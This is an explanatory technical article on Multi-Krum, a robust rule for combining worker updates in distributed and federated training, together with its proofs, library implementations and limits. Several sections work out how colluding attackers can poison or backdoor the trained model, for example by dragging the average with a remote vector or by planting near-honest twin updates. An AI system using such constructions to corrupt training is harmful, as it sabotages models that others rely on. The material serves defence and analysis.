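# Multi-Krum: choosing updates by Euclidean distance in distributed learning, and its limits against poisoning

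## Distributed training and the problem of false updates

Multi-Krum is a rule for combining the updates that many machines send to a server while jointly training one machine-learning model. It is meant to stop faulty or hostile machines from steering the model. It scores each update by its squared distance to its nearest neighbours, keeps the lowest-scoring updates and averages them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced Krum, which outputs a single update, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), and proposed extending it to several. Krum is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, a pun on "Byzantine", the computer science term for a machine that may behave arbitrarily.

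### One round of training

For the purposes of training, a neural network is a long list of numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, d, runs to billions in large models. A cost function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a dataset. Its gradient is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the cost. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, takes a step, and repeats with a fresh sample.

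The distributed version shares out the estimating among n machines, the workers. At the start of a round the server sends every worker the current parameters x. Each worker draws a sample from its data, computes a gradient estimate and returns it; this vector is the worker's update, V₁ for the first worker and so on up to Vₙ. The server then feeds all the updates into an aggregation rule F, which turns them into one vector, and moves the parameters:

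x(new) = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

where γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In the model that Blanchard and colleagues analyse, the rounds are synchronous, a worker that stays silent counts as having sent the zero vector, and the server itself follows the protocol. The honest updates are independent random draws centred on the true gradient g.

F is usually the plain average because averaging reduces noise. If each honest update has an expected squared error of dσ², where σ is the noise per coordinate, the average of n of them has an expected squared error of dσ²/n. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, treat averaging as the fastest rule and measure how much slower safer rules are.

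In federated learning, the training data stays on the devices that hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. Each round, the server sends the model to a random fraction of the devices. Each of these trains the model for many steps on its own examples and returns the result. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more examples. A device with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 steps before it reports back, so it contributes the total change to the parameters over those steps rather than a single gradient.

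McMahan and colleagues chose this design because communication was the bottleneck. They assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and devices that take part only when plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Local training cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. One person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everyone's data, so honest updates differ from each other by more than sampling noise. The server also cannot inspect the data behind an update. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems they did not address.

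The urgency of this problem depends on who owns the machines. In a data centre, the trouble is mostly equipment failure. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by GPU or memory faults. Their own run, Pluralis-8B, used strangers' machines to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. It had 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on home connections, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A program checked each machine's software package when it arrived. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with unvetted participants, each taking 30 local steps a round. Designers of such open runs have to plan for workers that send false updates.

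### Byzantine workers and what they want

A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything. The theory requires a rule to tolerate a fixed number f of these workers out of n, without identifying them to the server. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local data as possible causes of such behaviour, alongside malice.

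Checking every update takes a lot of computation. If the server has all n workers compute the same update from the same sample so that it can compare their answers, n machines do the work of one. Lidin and colleagues use a check that requires less computation in their setting. For a subset of participants each round, a validator applies each participant's update to the model and measures whether the loss on a small batch of data falls. This works because the organisers hold the training data. A federated server doesn't, so an aggregation rule that uses only the update vectors is attractive.

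Attackers differ in what they are after. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a broad survey of the field, distinguishes *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019)

The survey's section on attacks distinguishes untargeted attacks from backdoors. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or makes the model unusable. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on a few chosen inputs. In the survey's example, an image classifier labels a green car a bird whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture; in a "semantic" variant, it labels every green car a bird, with no mark needed. Some attacks fall in between, such as one that spoils the model for everyone except a small group. The difference matters for a rule based on distance because an update that plants a backdoor can look much like an ordinary one.

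Attackers also differ in what they can change. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the worker's software correctly computes an update from that data. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning because poisoned data does harm through the update it produces, so a rule that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands poisoned data.

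It is less clear whether data poisoning can achieve everything that model poisoning can. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports that model poisoning is the more serious threat, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite later work suggesting that the two are equivalent. Far more workers may also be able to carry out data poisoning, because it requires influence over the data but no control of the software.

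Attackers also differ in what they know. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see every honest update before sending their own, and act together. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes a much weaker attacker from earlier experiments, a single client acting alone with its own share of the data and some auxiliary data from the same distribution. It tries to make the model misclassify one chosen example with high confidence while training otherwise converges as normal. This attacker still sees the model's parameters, because the server sends them to every participant, but it does not see the other workers' updates. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) notes that realistic attacks tend to require less knowledge. A proof that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also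 covers the weaker ones, but an attack that works only when the attacker sees every honest update is weaker evidence of danger in practice.

How often an attacker can submit false updates also depends on who takes part in training. If a server samples a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions, an attacker with one phone may get only one chance. If a handful of institutions all take part in every round, an attacker among them can attack continuously and adjust as training goes on.

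### One worker can control an average

Blanchard and colleagues begin with a lemma about fixed linear rules, that is, rules of the form

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

with no weight equal to zero. The plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. Let U be any vector whatever, and let worker n be Byzantine. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and substitution gives F = U. That is the whole proof. With ten workers and a single parameter, suppose nine honest workers each send 1 and the attacker wants the average to be −1. It sends −19, and (9 − 19)/10 = −1.

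In the proof, the attacker uses the honest updates, but it can do nearly as well without seeing them. If its guess of their mean is off by e, the average misses U by (n − 1)/n times e, which is slightly less than e. When all workers draw their data from the same source, the gradient the attacker computes from its own data is an unbiased estimate of that mean. The server could stop the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which worker to exclude.

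An update of −19 is easy to spot among 1s, and limiting the size of updates helps. Lidin and colleagues rescale each update relative to the median length, so that no participant can dominate just by sending a large update. The weights then depend on the updates, so the lemma no longer applies. If no update can be longer than c, one worker can shift the average by at most 2c/n. But f workers acting together can shift it by f times as much, in any direction they choose and in every round.

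### Picking the update closest to all the others

A natural fix is to stop combining the updates and instead select the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. An extreme update is far from the others, so it should not be selected.

Against a lone attacker it does lose. Two attackers can defeat the rule, and a standard identity explains why. For any vector U, with B the barycentre (the plain average) of all n updates,

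Σ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − B‖² + Σ‖B − Vᵢ‖²

The last term does not depend on U, so the rule selects the update nearest to the average. A single Byzantine worker can move the average wherever it likes, but to do so it must send a distant vector, which is then too far from the average to be selected. Two colluding workers can get around this. One sends a distant vector that drags the average away from the honest updates, and the other sends the resulting average, which the server selects.

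If the honest updates have mean μ and the colluders want the server to select T, the remote colluder sends R = μ + (n − 1)(T − μ). With ten workers again, eight honest ones send 1 and the target is −1. The remote colluder sends −17 and its partner sends −1, so the average of all ten is −1.

| Update | Sum of squared distances to all others | The same, leaving out the remote update | Sum of plain distances to all others |
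|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1) | 328 | 4 | 20 |
| Colluder at the barycentre (−1) | 288 | 32 | 32 |
| Remote colluder (−17) | 2,848 | – | 160 |

The false update is selected, with a score of 288 against 328. More colluders make the attack easier to hide. With f colluders, f − 1 can drag the mean together, and each needs to be only (n − 1)/(f − 1) times as far from the honest mean as the target is. For 20 colluders among 100 workers, that is about five times as far, whereas a single remote vector would have to be 99 times as far.

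This is possible because squaring makes a vector's pull grow with its distance. With plain distances, the honest update wins in the example, with a sum of 20 against 32. Blanchard and colleagues loosely refer to "the sum of the distances" in their introduction, but their argument about the barycentre concerns squared distances.

The third column of the table leaves the remote vector out of the sum, which gives the honest updates a much better (lower) total, 4 compared with 32. Krum therefore scores each update only against its nearest neighbours and ignores distant ones.

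Blanchard and colleagues also considered a more thorough method, in which the server examines every subset of n − f updates and takes the one with the smallest diameter, the distance between its two most distant members. At least one such subset is entirely honest, so the chosen subset is at least as tight as that one. If fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the chosen subset must also contain an honest update, and any false update in it lies no further from that honest one than the diameter of the honest group. But the server would have to search every subset in every round, and there are 45 subsets for ten workers with two Byzantine and about 5 × 10²⁰ for 100 workers with 20 Byzantine. Krum also judges an update by a majority of its peers, but it uses the update's nearest neighbours instead of searching through subsets. This requires only the distances between pairs of updates, of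 which there are 4,950 for 100 workers.

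## How Multi-Krum scores and selects updates

Before training with Multi-Krum, the operator fixes f, the number of Byzantine workers to allow for, and m, the number of updates to average. Once the n updates of a round have arrived, the server does the following.

1. It computes the squared Euclidean distance ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² between every pair of updates, which means subtracting one vector from the other, squaring each of the d differences and adding them up.
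2. For each update it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of its distances to the others. The sum is the update's score.
3. It ranks the updates from the lowest score to the highest.
4. It averages the m updates with the lowest scores and moves the model by the result.

In symbols,

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ

F = (1/m) Σ Vᵢ, summed over the m updates with the lowest s(i)

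Krum is Multi-Krum with m = 1. If two updates tie for the lowest score, Blanchard and colleagues choose the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

Each score counts the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, one fewer than the n − f − 1 other honest workers an honest worker is sure to have. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain the difference as a safety margin. An honest update's score leaves out f + 1 of the other updates, and at most f of those can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Every neighbour counted, Byzantine or not, is therefore at least as close as some honest update. This means attackers cannot push an honest update's score above what the distances between honest updates allow, wherever they place their vectors.

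The rule also requires 2f + 2 < n. Up to f of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours may be Byzantine, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones, and the condition keeps that number above zero. The largest allowed f is 2 for seven workers, 3 for ten and 48 for 100. If n is only 2f + 1, the rule fails because f identical false updates are each other's only neighbours, so they score zero and are selected.

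### A worked example

Suppose there are seven workers, a model with two parameters, f = 2 and m = 5. Each score covers 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. Five workers are honest, and the two Byzantine workers send identical vectors, first (−5, −5), which is far from the honest group, and then (1.0, 0.6), which is near it.

| Update | Value | Score with false updates at (−5, −5) | Score with false updates at (1.0, 0.6) |
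|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| C | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D | (1.1, 1.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Each false update | as above | 140.45 | 0.26 |

A's squared distances to B, C, D and E are 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, and the three smallest add up to 0.12. Each of the two false updates at (−5, −5) is at distance zero from the other, but its next two neighbours are E at a squared distance of 68.45 and A at 72.00, for a total of 140.45. The server averages A to E and gets (1.0, 1.02). The plain average of all seven updates would be about (−0.71, −0.70), which points the opposite way. With m = 1, A and C would tie and the server would take A.

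In the second case, each false update scores 0.26, which is the sum of 0 for its identical twin and 0.13 each for B and E. B scores 0.28, so one of the twins takes fifth place instead of B, and the output moves to (0.96, 0.96). If the second attacker had stayed at (−5, −5), the first attacker's score would have included a third honest neighbour instead of the twin. It would have risen to 0.42, and the update would not have been selected. The false updates also lower E's score, because they are closer to E than B is.

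The attackers shifted one parameter by only 0.04 and the other by 0.06, but they did it with unremarkable updates and can repeat it every round.

Multi-Krum keeps or rejects each update whole and averages those it keeps, while other robust rules combine the updates differently. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. With the false updates at (−5, −5), it gives (0.9, 0.9), a vector that no worker sent. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end gives about (0.90, 0.93). The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates. It compares whole vectors, as Krum does, but the point need not be any worker's update, and the server has to find it by successive approximation.

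### Versions that share the name

In March 2017 Blanchard and colleagues proposed m-Krum. The server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m updates to average. Each pass has one update fewer, so every score uses one neighbour fewer. The condition tightens to 2f + 2 < n − m because the last passes still need enough updates. With 100 workers and f = 20, m can be at most 57. In the seven-worker example the server could select only one update, because the remaining six are too few for f = 2.

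The same paper's closing remarks mention an alternative that needs less computation: compute the scores once and take the m updates with the lowest scores. The paper leaves the resilience of this method as an open question. People now call this one-pass version Multi-Krum. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues adopted it in *AGGREGATHOR*, a system for attack-tolerant training they presented in 2019, with m as high as n − f − 2, or 78 for the same 100 workers.

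The two procedures can select different updates. When m-Krum removes a winner from a tight group, the rest of the group lose a close neighbour and their scores rise, whereas in a single pass the whole group keeps its low scores. Blanchard and colleagues estimated that iterating multiplies the computation by m. Much of that is avoidable because the distances between the remaining updates don't change and can be reused. Damaskinos and colleagues reuse them when they run Multi-Krum repeatedly inside Bulyan, a stricter rule.

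A further difference is easy to miss. Bareilles and colleagues define the score over the n − f points nearest to an update, counting the update itself. Its distance to itself is zero, so the sum covers n − f − 1 others, one more than in 2017. They remark that their definition and the original describe the same object, but they describe the original as using n − f − 1 neighbours. (Dividing the score by a constant, as they also do, has no effect on the ranking.)

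Counting one more neighbour can change the result. With four neighbours instead of three, the false updates at (1.0, 0.6) score 0.42 and B scores 0.41, so B keeps its place and the output is the honest average. But the larger count is not always safer. If the attackers move to (1.0, 0.65), four-neighbour scoring admits both of their updates in place of B and D, and the output becomes (0.94, 0.86), whereas three-neighbour scoring would admit only one. A robustness bound or an attack worked out for one count may therefore need adjusting for the other, particularly when n is small.

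### What the libraries compute

Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), from an open-source federated learning framework, implements the one-pass version with n − f − 2 neighbours. Its defaults are f = 0 and m = 1. With these defaults, it runs as Krum, selecting one worker's update each round, and each update's score ignores only the update farthest from it.

The code does not check that 2f + 2 < n. It sets n to the number of replies that arrive, and it uses one neighbour if n − f − 2 falls below one. Suppose the operator sets f = 3 and expects ten replies, so that each score uses five neighbours. If three honest workers drop out, seven replies remain and each score uses two neighbours. Three identical false updates, within the limit the operator set, then all score zero. If m is at most three, they determine the whole output, however far they are from the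 honest updates.

Flower Labs' code also differs from the published rule in the last step, where it weights the selected updates by the number of training examples each worker reports, as ordinary federated averaging does. A Byzantine worker can report any number. In the second case of the example, if the four selected honest workers report 100 examples each and the false one reports 10,000, the output moves from (0.96, 0.96) to about (1.00, 0.62), almost exactly the false update. The score still limits where that update can lie, but its share of the weight rises from one fifth to about 96%. An operator who wants the rule as published has to make the weights equal.

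Blades is a research library for testing attacks and defences. Its *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* takes a plain average and also defaults to m = 1. It does check the condition 2f + 2 < n, but it rejects only settings where 2f + 2 is greater than n. It would therefore run with ten workers and f = 4, even though the condition forbids equality.

Its scores also differ from the published ones. One function computes squared distances and the scoring function squares them again, so the code adds up fourth powers, which gives more weight to the farthest of the neighbours counted. With the false updates at (1.0, 0.6), each scores 0.034 against 0.029 for B, and the code keeps B. With them at (1.0, 0.65), it still selects one of them. The extra squaring probably matters little when all the distances are similar, but when scores are close, two libraries can select different workers from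 the same updates.

A worker can also send infinite or "not a number" (NaN) values, which may make every worker's score meaningless in a careless implementation. Damaskinos and colleagues built their version to handle such values, and call this crucial against real attackers.

### Computing cost

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of updates, and each distance takes about 3d operations because each parameter needs a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. Sorting the distances adds a term that depends only on n. Blanchard and colleagues give the total as of order n²(d + log n), which is effectively n²d for any large model. The computation therefore grows linearly with the number of parameters, d, and quadratically with the number of workers, n.

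With 100 workers and a model of a billion parameters, computing the distances between all 4,950 pairs of updates takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per round, compared with about 10¹¹ for plain averaging. A processor that sustains 10¹³ operations a second would finish in about 1.5 seconds. Storage is a bigger problem than computation, because the 100 updates occupy 400 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and the server must hold or reread all of them. To compute an average, it could add each update to a running total and then discard it. Since a squared distance is a sum over parameters, the server can process the updates in slices or share the slices among several machines.

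Flower Labs speed up the calculation with the identity

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

which turns all the pairs into one matrix multiplication, an operation that processors perform very efficiently. The drawback is rounding. The code compares whole models rather than the changes to them. In exact arithmetic the distances are the same, because all workers start the round from the same model. But the code subtracts large, nearly equal numbers to get a small one, and with long parameter vectors and small changes the rounding error could be as large as the differences between scores.

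Damaskinos and colleagues measured how much Multi-Krum slows training in a real cluster with 19 workers, one server, f = 4 and no attackers, using a small image classifier of 1.75 million parameters. With plain averaging, TensorFlow, the software on which they built their system, took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer. Part of the slowdown came from their framework, which was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging. Aggregation made up 27% of the running time. That share should fall for models whose gradients take longer to compute, and in their tests with ResNet50, a much larger network, Multi-Krum kept pace better as they added workers.

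### How many updates to average

The server uses only one worker's update when m = 1 and takes the plain average of all n updates, regardless of their scores, when m = n. Increasing m averages out more of the noise, leaving an expected squared error of dσ²/m if all m updates are honest. Each selected update has a weight of 1/m, so a larger m also reduces the effect of any false update that is selected.

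On the other hand, a larger m admits updates with worse scores. If f workers are Byzantine, only n − f updates are honest, so any m above that must include a false one. At m = n − f, as in the worked example, there are exactly as many places as honest updates, and each false update selected displaces an honest one. With a lower m, such as n − f − 2, Multi-Krum can leave out two honest updates without selecting a false one.

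The 2017 experiments, which used Spambase (4,601 emails for training spam filters) and MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits), had already shown that a low m can reduce accuracy. Conference reviewers of the draft by Blanchard and colleagues noted that, without an attack, Krum lagged far behind averaging, and one wrote that Krum's advantage appeared only once a third of the workers were Byzantine. That reviewer voted against the paper, arguing that few people would accept such a loss of accuracy to protect against so high a rate of failure.

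Another reviewer questioned how much the experiments could show. In one, honest workers computed each gradient from just three examples, with no reason given. Another compared errors at round 500. By then, even a worker using batches of 100 had processed only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, so training was still at an early stage. The Multi-Krum experiment used only m = n − f, which the reviewer called a "strongly omniscient choice" because it assumes the operator knows the number of attackers. The reviewer asked for results with other values of m to show the trade-off.

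Multi-Krum's advantage over Krum is better supported than the details of those tests. Bareilles and colleagues cite figures from the 2017 paper and three later works that all show Multi-Krum is more robust and faster, and they report that practitioners clearly prefer it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues later measured the loss of speed as "slowdown", the number of steps averaging needs to converge divided by the number the rule being tested needs, when nobody attacks. A value of 1 means no loss. Krum's slowdown can be as low as 1/n. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) gives Multi-Krum a slowdown of order m/n, while Damaskinos and colleagues give √(m/n). With 19 workers, f = 4 and m = 13, the formulas yield 0.68 and 0.83.

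The two figures probably measure different things. When sampling noise dominates, Multi-Krum's error after k steps is roughly proportional to 1/√(mk). Averaging's error is √(m/n) times as large after the same number of steps, and averaging needs m/n times as many steps to reach the same error. The definition is in terms of steps, so m/n fits it. By either measure, nearly all of the loss disappears when f is small compared with n and m is close to n.

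In the cluster experiment, the loss from noise was too small to notice. Damaskinos and colleagues attribute the whole 19% to computation, because with batches of 250 examples even a median-based rule needed no more steps than averaging. With batches of 20, the median-based rule failed to reach the same accuracy. Large batches reduce the noise in each honest update, so the number of updates the server averages matters less.

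### How many attackers to allow for

El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui call f a contract between the rule's designer and its user, under which the guarantee holds as long as no more than f workers are Byzantine. If about 1% of a data centre's machines fail each day, they suggest f = 0.01n, which gives Multi-Krum about 99% of the speed of averaging. An operator can estimate such a rate from equipment failure records, but setting f for deliberate attackers means guessing their intentions and resources.

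Overestimating the number of malicious workers, f, reduces the number of neighbours in each score and, if m depends on f, the number of updates in the average. When Damaskinos and colleagues raised f from 1 to 4 without any attack, Multi-Krum processed more updates per second but converged slightly more slowly, because each step was noisier.

When the server samples workers, the number of attackers also varies from round to round. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server draws 10 at random each round, it draws one attacker on average. But with f = 1, 26% of rounds would contain more attackers than the setting allows, and with f = 2, 6% would. The rule permits at most f = 3 for ten updates, and about 0.8% of rounds would exceed even that.

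When a round has more than f attackers, the guarantee no longer applies, but Multi-Krum does not necessarily select their updates. With f = 3 and ten updates, each score covers five neighbours. Four identical false updates far from the rest have only three false neighbours each, so their scores must include two distant honest updates. The six honest updates each have five honest neighbours, so they score lower and are preferred. With five attackers, each false update has four neighbours at distance zero and one distant honest neighbour, while each honest update has four honest neighbours at small distances and one distant false neighbour. The false updates now score lower, and with m = 5 they make up the entire output. A draw with five or more attackers occurs about once in 1,500 rounds. Training can last for thousands of rounds, and one such round is enough for an attacker who can choose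 any vector.

These odds depend heavily on the number of attackers and the size of the draw. With 20 Byzantine workers among the 100, about 11% of rounds exceed f = 3. If the server draws 20 workers instead of 10, f can rise to 8, and with 10 Byzantine workers in the population, fewer than one round in a million exceeds it. The larger draw is an effective remedy for this particular problem, but it requires more communication and four times as many distance computations.

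Some recent work tries to avoid having to specify f. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of finding the group of n − f updates with the smallest total squared distance to the group's own mean, which is much like the subset search that Krum was designed to avoid. Its method avoids searching through groups by giving each worker a probability of being honest. The server computes an average weighted by these probabilities, then revises each probability according to how far the worker's update lies from that average, relative to the current spread. It repeats both steps until the values settle. The estimated share of attackers follows from the probabilities and can change from round to round. The method assumes that fewer than half of the workers are malicious. Each repetition takes about as much computation as averaging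 the updates, with no comparison of pairs.

Karakulev and colleagues tested it with 20 workers on three image datasets. In one attack, Byzantine workers reversed their honest update and multiplied it by four. In another, they planted a backdoor by training on images with a small added mark and a false label. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with eight Byzantine workers and the data spread unevenly among all 20.

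| Rule | Accuracy under reversed updates | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 64% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 78% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum, m = 12 | 88% | 8% |
| Bayesian method | 88% | 8% |

Multi-Krum does as well as the new Bayesian method here, but the Bayesian method was not given the number of attackers. Karakulev and colleagues set Multi-Krum's m to 16, 12 and 11 in their three main configurations, which had four, eight and up to nine attackers. Each value is exactly the number of honest workers, which an operator could choose only by knowing the number of attackers. Multi-Krum still performed well with nine attackers among 20 workers, even though that breaks the condition 2f + 2 < n.

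A further experiment weakens the case for replacing Multi-Krum. Karakulev and colleagues kept m at 12 while they varied the share of attackers from none to 40%, and Multi-Krum suppressed the backdoor every time. A cautious fixed setting may therefore be enough when an operator knows an upper bound on the number of attackers. The Bayesian method is more useful when that bound is unknown, but it also relies on how far each update lies from the others.

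## What has been proved about Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues set out to prove that training with Krum still makes progress when f workers are Byzantine. Later researchers studied how far the output of a single round can lie from the average of the honest updates. This narrower question has led to stronger results, including the only sound proofs about the one-pass rule that people now call Multi-Krum.

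### The 2017 guarantee for Krum

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α below 90°, if it meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine workers send:

1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ is no larger than a fixed combination of the moments of an honest update.

Here E F is the output averaged over the workers' random samples, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The first condition requires the expected output to have a substantial component along the true gradient g. It holds whenever the expected output lies in a ball around g with radius ‖g‖ · sin α, because every vector in that ball has a component along g of at least (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖. The second condition rules out outputs that point in the right direction on average but are occasionally enormous.

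The theorem says that Krum has this property under three premises. The honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on g. The number of Byzantine workers satisfies 2f + 2 < n. And the gradient is long compared with the noise:

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f)² = 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) )

The quantity √d · σ is the typical error of one honest worker, measured over its whole update. The angle α satisfies sin α = η · √d · σ / ‖g‖, so when the gradient is twice the minimum length, sin α = 0.5 and α = 30°.

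With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the fraction in the formula is (90 + 475)/13, so η² is about 127 and η about 11.3. The gradient must therefore be more than about 11.3 times as long as a worker's typical error. If the gradient's length only equals that error, each worker has to reduce its error by a factor of about 11.3. Error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so the batches would have to be about 127 times as large, for instance about 4,060 examples instead of 32.

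| Byzantine workers among 25 | η | Growth in batch size if gradient and error are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 50 times |
| 1 | 7.2 | 52 times |
| 5 | 11.3 | 127 times |
| 11 (the maximum) | 58.6 | 3,438 times |

The bound appears loose, since in the first row it requires a sevenfold margin with no attackers. The looseness comes from the proof, which adds up the errors that all n updates could cause if selected, although Krum selects only one. As a result, η grows in proportion to n when the share of attackers stays the same, so the bound requires cleaner gradients for a larger group of workers. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, η is 36. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would do.

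### Why a selected false update cannot be far away

There is little to prove if Krum selects an honest update. The proof is harder if Krum selects a Byzantine update B, which can depend on the honest updates in any way. Blanchard and colleagues compare their argument to the median of a list of numbers. When most workers are honest, the median lies between two honest values, even if a Byzantine worker supplied it.

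At least n − 2f − 2 of B's neighbours are honest (13 in the example with 25 workers). Since B won, its score is no higher than that of any honest update V. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours therefore add up to no more than V's score.

V's score may include distances to Byzantine updates, but because of the safety margin in the neighbour count, each of these is no longer than the distance from V to some honest update. Distances between honest updates therefore limit V's whole score, and the expected square of such a distance is 2dσ². This puts B close to the average of its honest neighbours, wherever the attackers placed their other updates.

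The remaining step is from the average of those neighbours to g. Every honest update has mean g, but the neighbours' average can be biased because they are the honest updates that happen to lie near B, and the attackers chose where to put B. If B sits to one side of the honest group, its neighbours will tend to lie on that side too. The printed proof omits this bias and treats the average's expected value as g. Adding √((n − f)/(n − 2f − 2)) to η is enough to cover the bias, so the theorem still holds with a slightly larger constant. In the example, this adds 1.24, which brings 11.3 to about 12.5.

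### Convergence to a flat region

Blanchard and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, resilience in each round makes the gradient of the cost function tend to zero with probability 1 as training continues. Some of the assumptions are standard, such as a smooth cost function and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace (for example, 1/t in round t). Another is that the gradient points roughly outwards far from the origin, so that each step there leads back inwards and the parameters cannot grow without bound.

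The premise that causes trouble is the noise condition, which must hold at every point x:

η(n, f) · √d · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin α

where ∇Q(x) is the gradient of the cost function at x. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the noise would have to be zero there as well. Sampling noise usually does not vanish at a minimum, because different examples still pull the parameters in different directions. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, list this "vanishing variance" among the assumptions that often fail in practice, and they link those failures to successful attacks.

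Blanchard and colleagues accept the limitation and take their theorem to show only that the parameters reach a region where the gradient is no longer than η · √d · σ. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can exploit the noise to bias the choice of updates. With 25 workers and f = 5, the guarantee no longer holds once the gradient is less than 11.3 times a worker's typical error. This is most likely late in training, when gradients are short. Larger batches shrink the region but do not remove it.

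A flat region may also be a poor place to stop. The gradient is small near both good and poor minima, and near a saddle point, where the cost still falls in some directions. Damaskinos and colleagues therefore call such convergence "weak" Byzantine resilience, and warn that attackers may heavily influence which flat region the model reaches.

### From one selected update to several

None of this covers an average of several selected updates. In March 2017 Blanchard and colleagues claimed that m-Krum, the version that runs Krum repeatedly and removes the selected update after each pass, has the same η as Krum when n is "large enough". Their proof is a sketch that applies the Krum theorem to each pass in turn.

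The size of n matters more than the sketch suggests, because later passes have fewer updates to compare, which raises η when n is small. With 25 workers and f = 5, m can be as high as 12, and the twelfth pass has 14 updates left. For that pass η is 15.9, above the 11.3 that the result would give. The honest updates left after the first pass are also no longer independent random draws, because Krum has removed some of them for being central, and the sketch does not account for this.

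The same paper left the question open for the one-pass rule. Damaskinos and colleagues announced an answer in 2019, for any m up to n − f − 2. They argue that if every selected update lies in a cone around the true gradient, their average does too, because a cone is convex.

The idea is sound, but the proof does not show that every selected update qualifies. It follows the 2017 proof almost line by line, applied to the worst-scoring of the m selected updates. Two of its steps are valid only for Krum. First, it replaces the average of all m updates with that single update. Second, it treats this update as having the lowest score, and so a lower score than every honest update, when it actually ranks mth and scores lower only than the updates ranked below it. The honest updates among those may be the outliers, whose distances to the others are larger than average.

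The formula for η also differs between the lemma's statement, which divides by m, and the end of its proof, which divides by n − 2f − 2. With 25 workers, f = 5 and m = 18, the statement gives 10.1 and the proof gives 11.3, so even a correct proof along these lines would not have established the stated value.

El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui also claimed to settle the question in a May 2019 paper that they marked as work in progress. The paper contains the same lemma with nearly the same proof, including both faulty steps and the mismatch in the formula, so it adds no independent support.

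Farhadkhani and colleagues gave a valid proof in an appendix in 2022. Their rule, Multi-Krum*, counts one more neighbour than the original, which lets it tolerate any f below n/2. They call a rule an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if its output is always within λ · D of the honest average, where D is the diameter of the honest group.

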